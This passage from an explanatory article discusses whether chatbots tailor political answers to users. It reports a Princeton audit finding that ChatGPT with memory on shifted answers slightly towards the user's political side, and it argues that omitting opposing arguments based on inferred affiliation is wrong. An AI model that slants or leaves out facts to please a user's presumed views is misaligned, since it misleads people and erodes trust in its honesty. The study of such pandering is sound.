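A user's stated priorities justify focusing on certain consequences, but not changing the facts or leaving out the opposing case. Someone worried about household bills could get an answer about how the charge might affect prices, with the best arguments from both sides. Inferred party affiliation is a much weaker reason to change an answer. If a model infers that someone is a conservative Republican and so leaves out the case for the charge, it would be wrong about the quarter of that group who support it.

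### The Princeton audit

Some researchers study personalisation with simulated users, as *AI Pandering* (2026) does for ChatGPT and Grok. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test on real people's accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

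Participants installed a browser extension that sent the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory was on.

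Asking twice under each setting was important because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. On average, an answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side (p < 0.05).

This is a very small effect. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. The average would shift that much if one answer in twelve moved by one point and the others stayed the same. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory on would be further towards the user's side than a random answer with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

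The judges also found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

Comparing answers within the same account is a good way to isolate the effect of memory. But the analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data. The results rely on AI judges and cover one chatbot over four days. They may also understate personalisation as a whole, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The results don't show whether the answers changed anyone's opinion or vote.

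The average also combines two kinds of adaptation. ChatGPT may have left out arguments that a user would dislike, or it may have spent more words on issues the user had said were important. Listing the arguments in each pair of answers would help distinguish the two.
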